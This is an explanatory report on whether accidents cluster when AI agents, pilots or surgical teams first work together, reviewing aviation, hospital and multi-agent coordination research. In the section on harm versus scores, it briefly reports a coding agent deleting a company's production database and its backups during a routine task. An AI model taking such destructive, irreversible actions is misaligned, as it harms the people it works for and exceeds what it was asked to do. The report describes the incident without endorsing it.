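# Safety failures when AI agents and human operators are paired for the first time

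## What is a first pairing, and why might it be dangerous?

A first pairing is the first task that an AI agent does with another agent or with a person who instructs or supervises it. Developers tend to test an agent alone, or with partners it already works well with, and then release it to work with programs and people it was never tested with. The question of whether accidents cluster in first pairings spans several fields, including machine learning, aviation psychology and hospital medicine.

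Two simple pricing programs show how a pair can fail even when each program does its job. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print text on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how both prices then rose in a fixed pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

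If bordeebook's price is b, profnath moves to 0.9983b, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983b, or about 1.268b. The price grows by about 27% a cycle, doubling in roughly three days and rising more than fivefold in a week. A $135 book passes $23 million after 51 cycles. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, the same multiple of profnath's price as before.

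Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Bordeebook, Eisen guesses, did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if an order came in. If the rival's price is fixed, either rule sets one price and keeps it. Prices spiral upward only when the two rules' factors multiply to more than 1. A developer who tested profnath's rule against a copy of itself would have seen prices fall by a third of a percent a cycle, which is little cause for alarm. The same test of bordeebook's rule would have been more useful, because prices would have climbed by 61% a cycle. Both programs did share a defect, however, because neither had an upper limit on price. A limit would have stopped the spiral even if neither seller knew anything about the other.

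*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in multi-agent language-model systems, calls an effect composition-induced if it appears only when the parts are combined. The test is to remove the relation between the parts and see whether the effect disappears, as it does here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats feedback loops between agents as a distinct source of failure.

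The textbook is poor evidence about first pairings, though. The rules never changed, so the fiftieth cycle raised the price by the same percentage as the first, and the absurd prices took time to build. That delay may be typical. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), failures that emerge between individually safe agents often need time to spread and amplify.

### Conventions and grounding

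There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, points to around ten competing definitions in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, offers a workable definition of an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy, and acts towards goals that a user has set. The pricing programs are very simple agents by this definition. An operator is the person who directs or supervises an agent and may have to take over from it.

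A new pair most often lacks a shared convention, an arbitrary way of doing or saying something that works only if both partners share it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, one agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four actions, A to D. Her partner, Bob, sees the action and guesses the number. A right guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can bail out for 0.

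A pair that trains together settles on a private code, say A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, and can score 16. Another pair may swap B and C. If Bob from the first pair plays with Alice from the second and sticks to his code, he reads 1 and 4 correctly but gets 2 and 3 wrong. His average score is zero, no better than refusing to play. If the codes are picked at random, only one number in four matches on average, and the expected score is −8. Neither code is better than the other. Bob can learn the new one because he sees the true number after every round, but he learns by making mistakes. That is acceptable in a game where a mistake only lowers the score, but much less acceptable if the first wrong guess deletes something.

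People avoid many such mistakes by grounding, in which partners check that they mean the same thing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, split each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person says something, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it. Both need only believe that the understanding is good enough for current purposes. In one recorded conversation, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, and the speaker confirms. More often people settle for weaker evidence, such as a nod or a sensible next remark.

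A sensible reply is only weak evidence that a partner has understood, because a partner who misunderstood may also give one. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language-model agents a maze to solve, hid roughly half the cells from each agent, and required both to agree on every move. In one run, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening exchange didn't reveal the mismatch. Both agents were copies of the same model, grok-3, which shows that even identical partners can lack a common convention if neither states it.

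### New partner, new task, new version

Partner novelty means that the partner is unfamiliar, even if both parties know the task well. Task novelty means that a party is new to the task or the system, even if the partner is familiar. The two often occur together. For example, a nurse's first day on a ward brings both new colleagues and new equipment. Researchers cannot determine which kind of novelty caused the harm unless their study separates the two.

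Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, came closer than most to separating the effect of practice at a task from the effect of familiarity with a partner. A "director" described 12 abstract figures to a "matcher" behind a screen, who arranged a second set in the same order. After six trials, the director started again with a new matcher. When the new matcher knew nothing of the earlier trials, the average time fell from 304 seconds to 48 with the first matcher, then rose to 196 with the second. The director's practice helped, but most of the gain did not carry over to the new partner.

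Part of that jump is still task novelty, because the new matcher had never seen the figures. In two other groups, the new matcher had already seen them. When the matcher had sat silently beside the director throughout, the change of partner raised the time only from 44 seconds to 70. When the matcher had watched and heard everything over a video link from the next room, the time rose from 55 seconds to 128. These two matchers had much the same information, so the times probably differed because directors were less sure what the remote viewer had taken in. This suggests that a new partner adds time even when the task is familiar, and that the amount depends partly on what each side believes the other knows.

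The disadvantage was extra time. Matchers misplaced 2.3% of the figures, with no significant difference between the groups. The students had no deadline and could ask questions freely, so they could talk until they understood each other. A pair that has to act in seconds may not be able to do that.

Updating a familiar AI system creates a different problem. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes experiments in which workers could accept an AI system's recommendation, initially right 80% of the time, or do the job themselves at a cost. Workers gradually learned where the system erred. An update that introduced errors in new places hurt the team's results, even though the system had become more accurate overall. An unfamiliar system at least prompts some caution, but users of an updated one keep habits that fitted the old version and may not know that they need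 to check.

Many agents start each session with no record of earlier ones. Those in the maze study had only their map, the rules and the conversation so far. Such an agent is in a first pairing with every user in every session, while the user may be in a hundredth session and feel at home. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark quote a pair who needed 54 words to place one figure on the first trial and four words, including "stair climber", on the sixth. A person who has used an agent for weeks will tend to shorten their requests in the same way, but the agent has no record of what the short forms stand for. If it acts on a plausible guess, neither side gets any sign of the mismatch.

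The asymmetry has an advantage, because an agent that resets is fairly predictable as long as its developer doesn't change it. Giving it memory creates other problems. Wang and colleagues found that behaviour had drifted over repeated use in 56 of their 695 incidents.

### Four research traditions

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an independently trained partner without any practice together. Researchers compare how well an agent performs in self-play, with copies of itself or the partners it trained with, and in cross-play, with agents from separate training runs or different models. A large drop in performance from self-play to cross-play is a sign of private conventions that new partners don't share.

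Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can join teammates it does not know or control. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed it as a challenge to the field. The paper proposed testing a candidate agent by substituting it for a randomly chosen member of a competent team and recording how the team performs.

Research on automation surprise examines, from the operator's side, cases in which an automated system does something the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Its classic subjects are airline pilots, who are trained and use equipment with fixed functions, so applying the findings to ordinary users and systems that take open-ended requests requires some care.

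Handoff research covers how unfinished work passes from one party to another, along with the information and responsibility attached to it. Hospital shift changes are a standard example. A takeover is a handoff in which a person resumes direct control from an automated system, with very little time for explanation.

### Harm and low scores

These traditions do not all measure the same thing. Stone and colleagues begin with the example of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing which of them has a phone or first-aid training. If they fail, the cyclist could die. But Stone and colleagues test agents by adding up a score, such as goals scored or time taken, and most experiments with artificial agents have done the same.

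A safety failure, more narrowly, is harm or a loss of control that could lead to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a report for the OECD (Perset and Aranda, 2024), defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. Both definitions expressly cover interactions between AI systems. The textbook spiral was at most a trivial incident, if the sellers lost ordinary sales. An unsolved maze is neither an incident nor a hazard. Yang and colleagues similarly count a drop in accuracy as a security failure only if it violates a stated property that the system was supposed to protect.

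Scores can also be a poor measure of harm. The students with new partners were slower but made few errors. By contrast, Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds during a routine task. An average over many tasks would record that as one failure among many successes. A low cross-play score does show that partners misunderstand each other, which can contribute to an accident, but whether harm follows depends on what the agents are able to do and whether anyone can reverse their actions.

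### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that a human operator and an AI agent are more likely to cause harm on their first task together than on later ones, even when the tasks are equally difficult and each party's own skill stays the same. New partners lack shared conventions and have not yet learned where the other goes wrong. First-contact reliability is how often a party gets through a first pairing without causing harm. If the hypothesis is right, it is lower than the party's reliability with a familiar partner.

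The main competing explanation is that danger grows later, as operators come to trust the agent more than they should. After months without trouble they check less, like the Tesla driver in the incident study whose hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of his last 37 minutes on Autopilot. Both explanations could be true of the same pair, with risk high at the start, lower after some practice, and higher again once the operator stops checking carefully.

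Existing incident records don't show whether first pairings are especially dangerous. Wang and colleagues assigned 1,142 failure labels to their 695 incidents, and 154 of these labels belong to types that build up over repeated use. The rest could occur in any session, including the first, but Wang and colleagues did not code for how long the operator and agent had worked together. They also caution that their counts reflect what people reported and don't measure how often each failure happens.

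Even if we had a clear answer about h(1), its importance would depend on how many tasks each pair does together. Suppose harm is three times as likely on the first task as on any later one. If a pair does 100 tasks together, about 97% of the expected harm still comes after the first task. But if an agent gets a new partner for every task, every task carries the tripled risk.

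## Do human teams have more accidents when they are new to each other?

Records of AI incidents don't show how long an agent and its operator had worked together, but airline accident files sometimes show this for pilots. A captain and first officer who have never met have each passed tests in their own job, and both follow the same written procedures. So if new pairs of pilots have more accidents, lack of skill is a less obvious explanation than in most workplaces.

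### Accidents on the first flight together

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, looked for this pattern in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. People died in 23 of them.

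For 16 of the accidents, the files showed whether the two pilots had flown together before. Seven of the 16 (44%) happened on the pair's first flight. For 15 accidents, the files also showed whether it was the pair's first day together, and in 11 (73%) it was.

These shares mean little unless we know how often pilots fly with a new partner when nothing goes wrong. The NTSB asked four airlines how long an average pair stayed together in a randomly chosen month of 1993. At one major airline, the average pair made about 36 flights together, so about one flight in 36, or 2.8%, was a pair's first together. At a small passenger airline, the average was between 9 and 10 flights, so 10.5% were first flights together.

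The NTSB only compared these percentages, but they also give a rough estimate of how much higher the accident rate is on first flights. If a₁ accidents happen on f₁ first flights and a₂ accidents on f₂ later flights, the rates are a₁/f₁ and a₂/f₂, and the first is (a₁/a₂) ÷ (f₁/f₂) times the second. This is the odds of a first flight among accidents divided by the odds among all flights. The odds are 7/9, or 0.78, among the accidents and 0.105/0.895, or 0.117, at the small passenger airline, which gives an estimated accident rate 6.6 times as high on first flights as on later ones. The same calculation works for first days, where the odds among accidents are 11/4.

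| Comparison airline | First flights, as a share of all flights | Accident rate on first flights, relative to later ones | First days, as a share of all days | Accident rate on first days, relative to later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 27 times | 6.8% | 38 times |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | 19 times | not available | – |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | 10 times | not available | – |
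| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 6.6 times | 30.3% | 6.3 times |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even at the highest base rate, 10.5%, we would expect fewer than two first flights among 16 accidents. The probability of seven or more is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,500. At a base rate of 30.3%, the probability of 11 or more first days among 15 accidents is also about 0.0007. The second result doesn't independently confirm the first, because every first flight is also on a first day.

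The higher risk seems to have lasted beyond the first flight. Besides the seven accidents on first flights, four happened later on the pair's first day and four on subsequent days. In the sixteenth case, the pilots had flown together earlier that day, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had also flown together on previous days. The airlines' figures imply that a pair made between two and three flights a day, so the one or two remaining flights of the first day had as many accidents as all the flights of later days. There are too few cases to tell whether the first flight was more dangerous than the rest of that day.

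If newness caused the excess, making first flights as safe as later ones would have prevented roughly four in ten of these accidents.

### Problems with the accident figures

The files for 21 of the 37 accidents did not show whether the pilots were on their first flight together. If investigators tended to record how well the pilots knew each other only when they were strangers, 7 in 16 is too high. In the worst case, none of the 21 was a first flight and the true share is 7 in 37, or 19%. At the highest base rate, first flights would then be about twice as dangerous as later ones, and chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme about 9% of the time. At the lowest base rate, they would still be eight times as dangerous. The NTSB checked its data on how long pilots had been awake for this kind of bias and found none, but it describes no such check for familiarity.

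The base rates also come from different years from the accidents, and from only four airlines. Some of the accidents involved small carriers, such as Air Illinois and Reeve Aleutian Airways, which may have changed their crews more often. But for 44% of flights to normally be a pair's first, the average pair would have to split up after 2.3 flights. The NTSB may also have overstated how common new pairs were, because it counted flights within a single month, so two pilots who had flown together in an earlier month could count as new. Correcting for that would make first flights look more dangerous.

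A harder problem is that the NTSB included only accidents it had already blamed on the crew. An investigator who learns that two pilots had just met may be quicker to find fault with their teamwork. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, offers a partial check. It covers 50 accidents from 1991 to 2010, including 16 that investigators had not blamed on the pilots. If unfamiliarity causes pilots to make mistakes, new pairs should be more common in the accidents blamed on pilots than in the others.

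Boss and colleagues did not find that accidents blamed on the pilots were significantly more likely than other accidents to involve a new pairing. Of 46 accidents with data, 25 happened on the first day of a pairing, and the share was almost the same whether or not investigators had blamed the pilots (p = 0.92). Of 24 accidents, 11 involved pilots on their first trip together, again with no significant difference (p = 0.48). These results count somewhat against the NTSB's, but less than they appear to. Boss and colleagues counted the first day of the current trip, even if the pilots had made earlier trips together, so if a trip lasts two days, half of all days are first days. And with 24 accidents divided between two groups, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

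Boss and colleagues had no data on how often ordinary flights have new crews, so their figures can't support their conclusion that accident rates were higher among less familiar crews. They also wrongly give the share of first trips as 54%, which is the share of pilots who had flown together before.

New pairs may also differ from old ones in job experience. Of the 32 first officers whose length of service the NTSB knew, 17 were in their first year in that position at the airline. A recently hired first officer has flown with few captains, so is more likely to be paired with a stranger, and also has less practice at the job. The effects of a new partner and a new job are therefore hard to separate here. The NTSB also could not establish that the first officers in its sample were unusually inexperienced, because they had less experience than those at one of the major airlines but about as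 much as those at the other.

Delays are another possible confounder (something that affects both the pairing and the outcome). Seventeen of 31 accident flights (55%) were running late, compared with 17% to 35% of flights in ordinary samples. A disrupted schedule can produce both a hurried flight and an improvised crew. The NTSB ruled out one other explanation of this kind. Captains often take the controls when they fly with someone new, and the captain was flying in most of the accidents, but seven of the 12 captain-flown accident flights with data were not the pair's first.

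The most plausible way for newness to cause an accident is that one pilot fails to correct the other. The NTSB found an unchallenged error in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 17 of them, the captain made a poor decision, such as continuing a landing that should have been abandoned, and the first officer did not object. A pilot may also misjudge what a partner knows. In December 1990, the crew of a DC-9 got lost in poor visibility at Detroit and taxied onto an active runway, where a Boeing 727 that was taking off hit their plane. The first officer had wrongly claimed to know the airport, and the captain followed his directions. A captain who had flown with him for a month would have known better how far to trust those directions.

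The data don't confirm this mechanism, though. When the NTSB compared the accident crews with each other, those who had just met did not make noticeably more errors, or different ones. The only characteristic clearly linked to errors was how long the pilots had been awake. The NTSB may have found no other clear links because it had so few crews to compare.

The absolute risk can be very small even when the relative risk is large. Boss and colleagues count 34 major accidents blamed on pilots in a period with more than 139 million departures, or about one per four million departures. A rate 27 times higher would still be only about one per 150,000.

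### The NASA simulator study

In a simulator, researchers can give every crew the same emergency, so they don't need to estimate base rates. NASA did this with 20 volunteer airline crews in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986), an experiment designed to study fatigue. Ten crews flew the simulator two to three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul work. The other ten had been off duty for at least three days. Each crew flew a realistic trip with a mechanical fault that sharply increased the workload.

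The crews who had just come off duty were significantly more tired, as expected. But an expert observer rated their performance significantly better on several points relevant to safety. They also talked to each other more.

The experiment's result is usually explained by familiarity. According to the NTSB, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. The NTSB thought its own accident figures supported this result. The two studies are not fully independent, because John Lauber, one of the NASA researchers, was a member of the NTSB when it adopted the 1994 report.

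Recent practice, rather than familiarity, could explain why the tired crews did better. They had been flying that day, while the rested crews had not flown for at least three days. Separating practice from familiarity would have required a third group of pilots who had worked the same three days with other partners. Fatigue can't explain the tired crews' advantage and may have hidden part of it. The rested crews had not flown together recently, but they may have done so before. No one was at risk in the simulator, so the experiment measured performance, not harm.

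### Surgeons and their assistants

Complications after surgery are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can follow how the risk changes as a pair gains experience together. The most detailed study is *The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant* (Stelzl, Polazzi and colleagues, 2025). It covers 8,546 operations in 14 departments of four French university hospitals, performed by 1,109 pairs drawn from 45 senior surgeons and 369 assistants. For each operation, the researchers counted how many the pair had already done together and checked whether the patient had a serious problem within 30 days: a major complication, an unplanned second operation, a prolonged stay in intensive care, or death.

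Over a pair's first 15 operations, the share of patients with at least one of these problems fell from 23.0% to 16.5%. Unplanned second operations fell from 8.8% to 5.2%. Deaths fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, but the overall link between familiarity and deaths was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the first-pairing hypothesis, but the effect is much smaller than we would expect from the aviation figures. Patients were about 1.4 times as likely to have a serious problem at the start of a pair's work together as after 15 operations.

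The steep early drop comes partly from an assumption in the analysis. Stelzl and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of a pair's experience cuts the odds of a problem by about the same proportion, so going from two operations to four helps as much as going from eight to 16. Such a curve always falls fastest at the beginning. The study is good evidence that risk falls with shared experience, but weaker evidence that the first operation is especially dangerous.

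Studies of surgeons and anaesthetists have found similar results. A Canadian analysis of more than 711,000 procedures linked familiarity with fewer serious complications within 90 days in two groups of gastrointestinal operations, gynaecological cancer surgery and spinal surgery (summarised in Danford, 2025, *Study: Surgeon-anesthesiologist familiarity could reduce complications in select surgeries*). *Evaluating the impact of operative team familiarity* found that, among US Medicare patients having heart surgery, familiar teams had about 11% lower odds of death or serious complications within 30 days, after adjusting for the patients' risk. These studies compare pairs who work together more with pairs who work together less, so they provide little evidence about a pair's first operation.

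### Do familiar pairs get easier patients?

Hospitals do not assign surgical teams at random. Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"*, object that the French hospitals may have given lower-risk operations to pairs who knew each other well. Stelzl and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for recorded differences. A surgeon may ask for a trusted assistant, or avoid an unknown one, because of something about the case that is not in the database.

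A simple comparison can also understate any benefit of familiarity, because familiar teams may treat riskier patients. *Impact of Greater Surgeon–Anaesthetist Familiarity on Post-Operative Outcomes* (Patel, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) covers 792 major cancer operations at a British hospital over about ten years. The pairs who worked together most were significantly more likely to operate on high-risk patients. Among high-risk patients, 37.9% of those treated by the frequent pairs had complications, compared with 42.8% of those treated by the other pairs. After the researchers matched patients by age and other illnesses, the figures were 35.2% and 42.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

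So we can't assume that the choice of patients always flatters familiar teams. Whether it does depends on the hospital.

Individual skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. By their fifteenth operation with the same surgeon, an assistant has usually also spent longer in the department and done more operations with everyone else. Some of the fall in complications may come from that general experience, which the assistant would keep when paired with a new surgeon.

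### Do bad pairs split up?

The risk curve could fall even if no pair ever improved. Suppose half of all new pairs are well matched and have serious problems in 13% of operations, while the other half are badly matched and have them in 33%. The average at the start is 23%. If every well-matched pair stays together but four in five of the badly matched pairs split up, the average among the remaining pairs falls to about 16%, which is very close to what the French study found.

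Bad pairs splitting up could explain the whole decline only if hospitals were very good at separating them or the pairs themselves were very good at avoiding each other. That seems unlikely, but it is quite possible that such splits explain part of the decline. The French pairs averaged fewer than eight operations each during the study, so many never reached a fifteenth, and the pairs with the most operations are an unusual group. Patel and colleagues' study is more vulnerable to this problem because it classed a pair as high-volume if they did at least 23 operations over the whole period, and so counted even their first operation as the work of a familiar pair. That design can show that lasting pairs do well, but not that they did worse when they were new.

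Fixing pairs in advance gives bad pairs little chance to drop out. In the hospital described in *Impact of Team Familiarity in the Operating Room on Surgical Complications*, each senior surgeon worked with the same junior for six months, and the researchers compared patients from the first month with patients from the last. But the juniors also gained half a year of experience, and there were only 117 patients.

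Another solution is to compare each pair with itself. Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, using 33,374 operations at a Chicago hospital. They studied three pairings: the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who works beside the surgeon in the sterile area; the surgeon and the circulating nurse, who works outside it; and the two nurses. They measured familiarity as the number of operations a pair had done together in the previous six months.

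The researchers began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, to decide what to hold constant. A nurse manager at the hospital chooses the nurses for each operation based on the surgeon, the type of procedure, who is available and what other operating rooms need. If the manager tends to pair surgeons with skilled nurses they already know, the effect of skill could look like an effect of familiarity. In the graph, every path that could mislead in this way passes through the identity of the chosen staff. The researchers therefore gave each surgeon and nurse a separate baseline, so that a nurse's general speed would not be mistaken for a benefit of familiarity.

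With these baselines in place, an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity between surgeon and scrub nurse still shortened operations by between 1.9 and 3.7 minutes. The researchers then gave each pair its own baseline as well, which addresses the objection that bad pairs split up. A pair baseline removes any advantage held by pairs that were well matched from the start and leaves only the change over time. The effect for surgeons and scrub nurses remained.

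Working together more did not measurably shorten operations for pairs of surgeons and circulating nurses. The initial estimate was a reduction of 0.018 standard deviations in operating time, but it shrank to 0.001 when each pair's operations were compared only with that pair's other operations. This is what we would expect if the apparent benefit came from well-matched pairs working together more often. However, the second estimate is imprecise enough that an effect of the original size is still possible.

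The Chicago study's baselines capture only what stays constant, so if a nurse becomes more skilled over the same months, familiarity can still look more useful than it is. The researchers also assume that the manager doesn't choose nurses according to the patient's condition, which they say is generally true. They left out pairs with fewer than five operations together, which removed many of the pairs most relevant to first contact. The study measured time, and a few extra minutes in the operating room may cost money without hurting anybody.

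Random assignment would deal with most of these objections. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues point to a study by Chen (2021) that came close by using emergency admissions, where it is largely chance whether a patient's doctors have worked together before. Randomised trials are rare. *Operating room organization and surgical performance* (Pasquer, Ducarroz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 76 studies of how hospitals organise operations. Only 15 concerned team stability, and only four of all 76 were randomised trials. Five studies found fewer complications with stable teams, but the review describes the literature as scarce and of poor quality.

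Sheng and colleagues call for a trial directly comparing familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and for tests of whether simulation training or structured briefings could help strangers work well together sooner. A trial would need about 600 patients in each group, roughly ten times as many as in the study with fixed pairs, to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the French hospitals.

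## Why do agents that were trained together fail with a stranger?

Surgeons and pilots gain skill while they get to know their partners, so it is hard to tell whether skill or familiarity makes them safer. Researchers can hold an artificial agent's skill constant by stopping its training, then keep the task the same and change only the partner. If the agent learned by self-play, its performance often collapses with a new partner.

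In self-play, an agent is trained by reinforcement learning with copies of itself or other agents that are also learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded a high reward. Developers like self-play because it needs no human data and the agent's partners improve as fast as the agent does.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that an opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help the agent, whereas a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a route worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner does something else and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

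### The lever game

Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small game. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn its reward, and otherwise they earn nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

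At the start of training, both agents pull levers at random. Any lever has a one in ten chance of a match, so a lever that scores 1 for a match averages 0.1 and the 0.9 lever averages 0.09. Training therefore steers both agents away from the 0.9 lever. Suppose they match on lever 3 a few times by chance. Each becomes more likely to pull lever 3, which makes lever 3 a better choice for the other. Before long both pull it every time and score 1, the highest possible score.

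Another training run may settle on lever 7 for equally accidental reasons. The nine levers are identical under the rules, so two separate runs have a one in nine chance of settling on the same one. Agents from separate runs therefore average 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0, or about 0.11. Two untrained agents pulling levers at random would average 0.099, so training barely improves an agent's score with a stranger.

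The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from the others under the rules, so two developers who have never spoken could each work out that their agents should pull it. Agents trained through self-play don't learn to choose it because they can score 1 with their training partner by settling on another lever.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if enough other developers reason the same way. Suppose a share q of possible partners pull it and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9q on average, and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better once q exceeds about 11%, but below that, a developer who prepares for strangers does slightly worse than one who doesn't.

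### Measuring the gap

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. In a two-player game, one training run, A, produces a policy A₁ for the first player and a policy A₂ for the second. J(A₁, A₂) is the total reward they earn in a game, averaged over many games. If a game has several steps, the total is the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The self-play score of run A is simply:

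J(A₁, A₂)

The cross-play score within one training method, M, as Ni and colleagues define it, is:

XP(M) = E[½ (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂))]

A and B are independent runs of M that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. E is the average over all such pairs. The formula averages two seatings because the players may have different jobs, and A may do one well and the other badly.

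The cross-play score between two methods, M and N, has the same form, but run A now comes from M and run B from N:

XP(M, N) = E[½ (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂))]

Self-play training adjusts A₁ and A₂ to maximize their joint score, J(A₁, A₂). This score doesn't depend on B₂, a partner they didn't train with, so a rise in the score doesn't let us predict how well A₁ will do with B₂.

Researchers often show all the pairings in a cross-play matrix. Each row is an agent in the first seat, each column is an agent in the second, and each cell is the pair's average score. The matrix below is for the lever game. Runs A and B used plain self-play, and runs C and D used a method that picks the lever the rules single out.

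| | A (lever 3) | B (lever 7) | C (0.9 lever) | D (0.9 lever) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (lever 3)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B (lever 7)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C (0.9 lever)** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **D (0.9 lever)** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the self-play scores, and every other cell shows a cross-play score, from a pairing of strangers. A developer who looked only at the diagonal would choose A or B. But A and B, which were trained with plain self-play, score 0 with each other in this small sample, though the average would approach 0.11 over many runs. C and D, which were trained with the other method, score 0.9 with each other but 0 with A or B, as the top right and bottom left cells show.

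### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and have to play cards in the right order. They can give each other hints, but a hint can only point out all the cards of one colour or one number. The game ends early after three wrong cards. The researchers trained 12 agents with what was then the best method, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

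The agents had turned hints into private codes that differed between training runs. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game each with a self-play agent. The pairs averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended early because of wrong cards. With an agent trained to avoid arbitrary codes, the same people averaged 15.75 and lost 45% of games this way, so their lack of skill explains only part of the failure. The self-play agent was also relatively compatible with agents trained from other seeds, averaging 20.99 with them. Good cross-play within one method therefore does not guarantee that an agent can work with people.

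Carroll and colleagues studied human partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. The self-play agents played very well when paired with themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human players. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, who each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents that had trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher than self-play agents (p = 0.01).

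That result is less secure than it looks. The researchers left out 41 games, some because the person had mostly tested the agent's limits instead of trying to cooperate, as some users of a released agent would also do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The difference was also smaller with real people than with the imitation program, probably because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agent usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and it kept bumping into its human partner until the person gave way. People learned to stay out of its way, but the agent didn't adapt to them because its training was over.

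### Private codes or unfamiliar situations?

An agent can fail with a stranger even when the stranger doesn't use a different convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other. Bob can always tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need a convention. Bob still fails with a new Alice because his training partner always pressed the same few buttons, and he never learned what the other bulbs mean.

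Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the gap in *Overcooked* has this cause. They collected situations that arise when agents from different runs play together, then trained new agents in self-play, starting each game from one of these situations. The new agents still never trained with a stranger, so they had no chance to agree on conventions with one.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
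|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, probably because they offer few good ways to play. In the other three, varied starts raised the cross-play score considerably, more than doubling it in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap in this game. That fits Forced Coordination very well, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in the other two.

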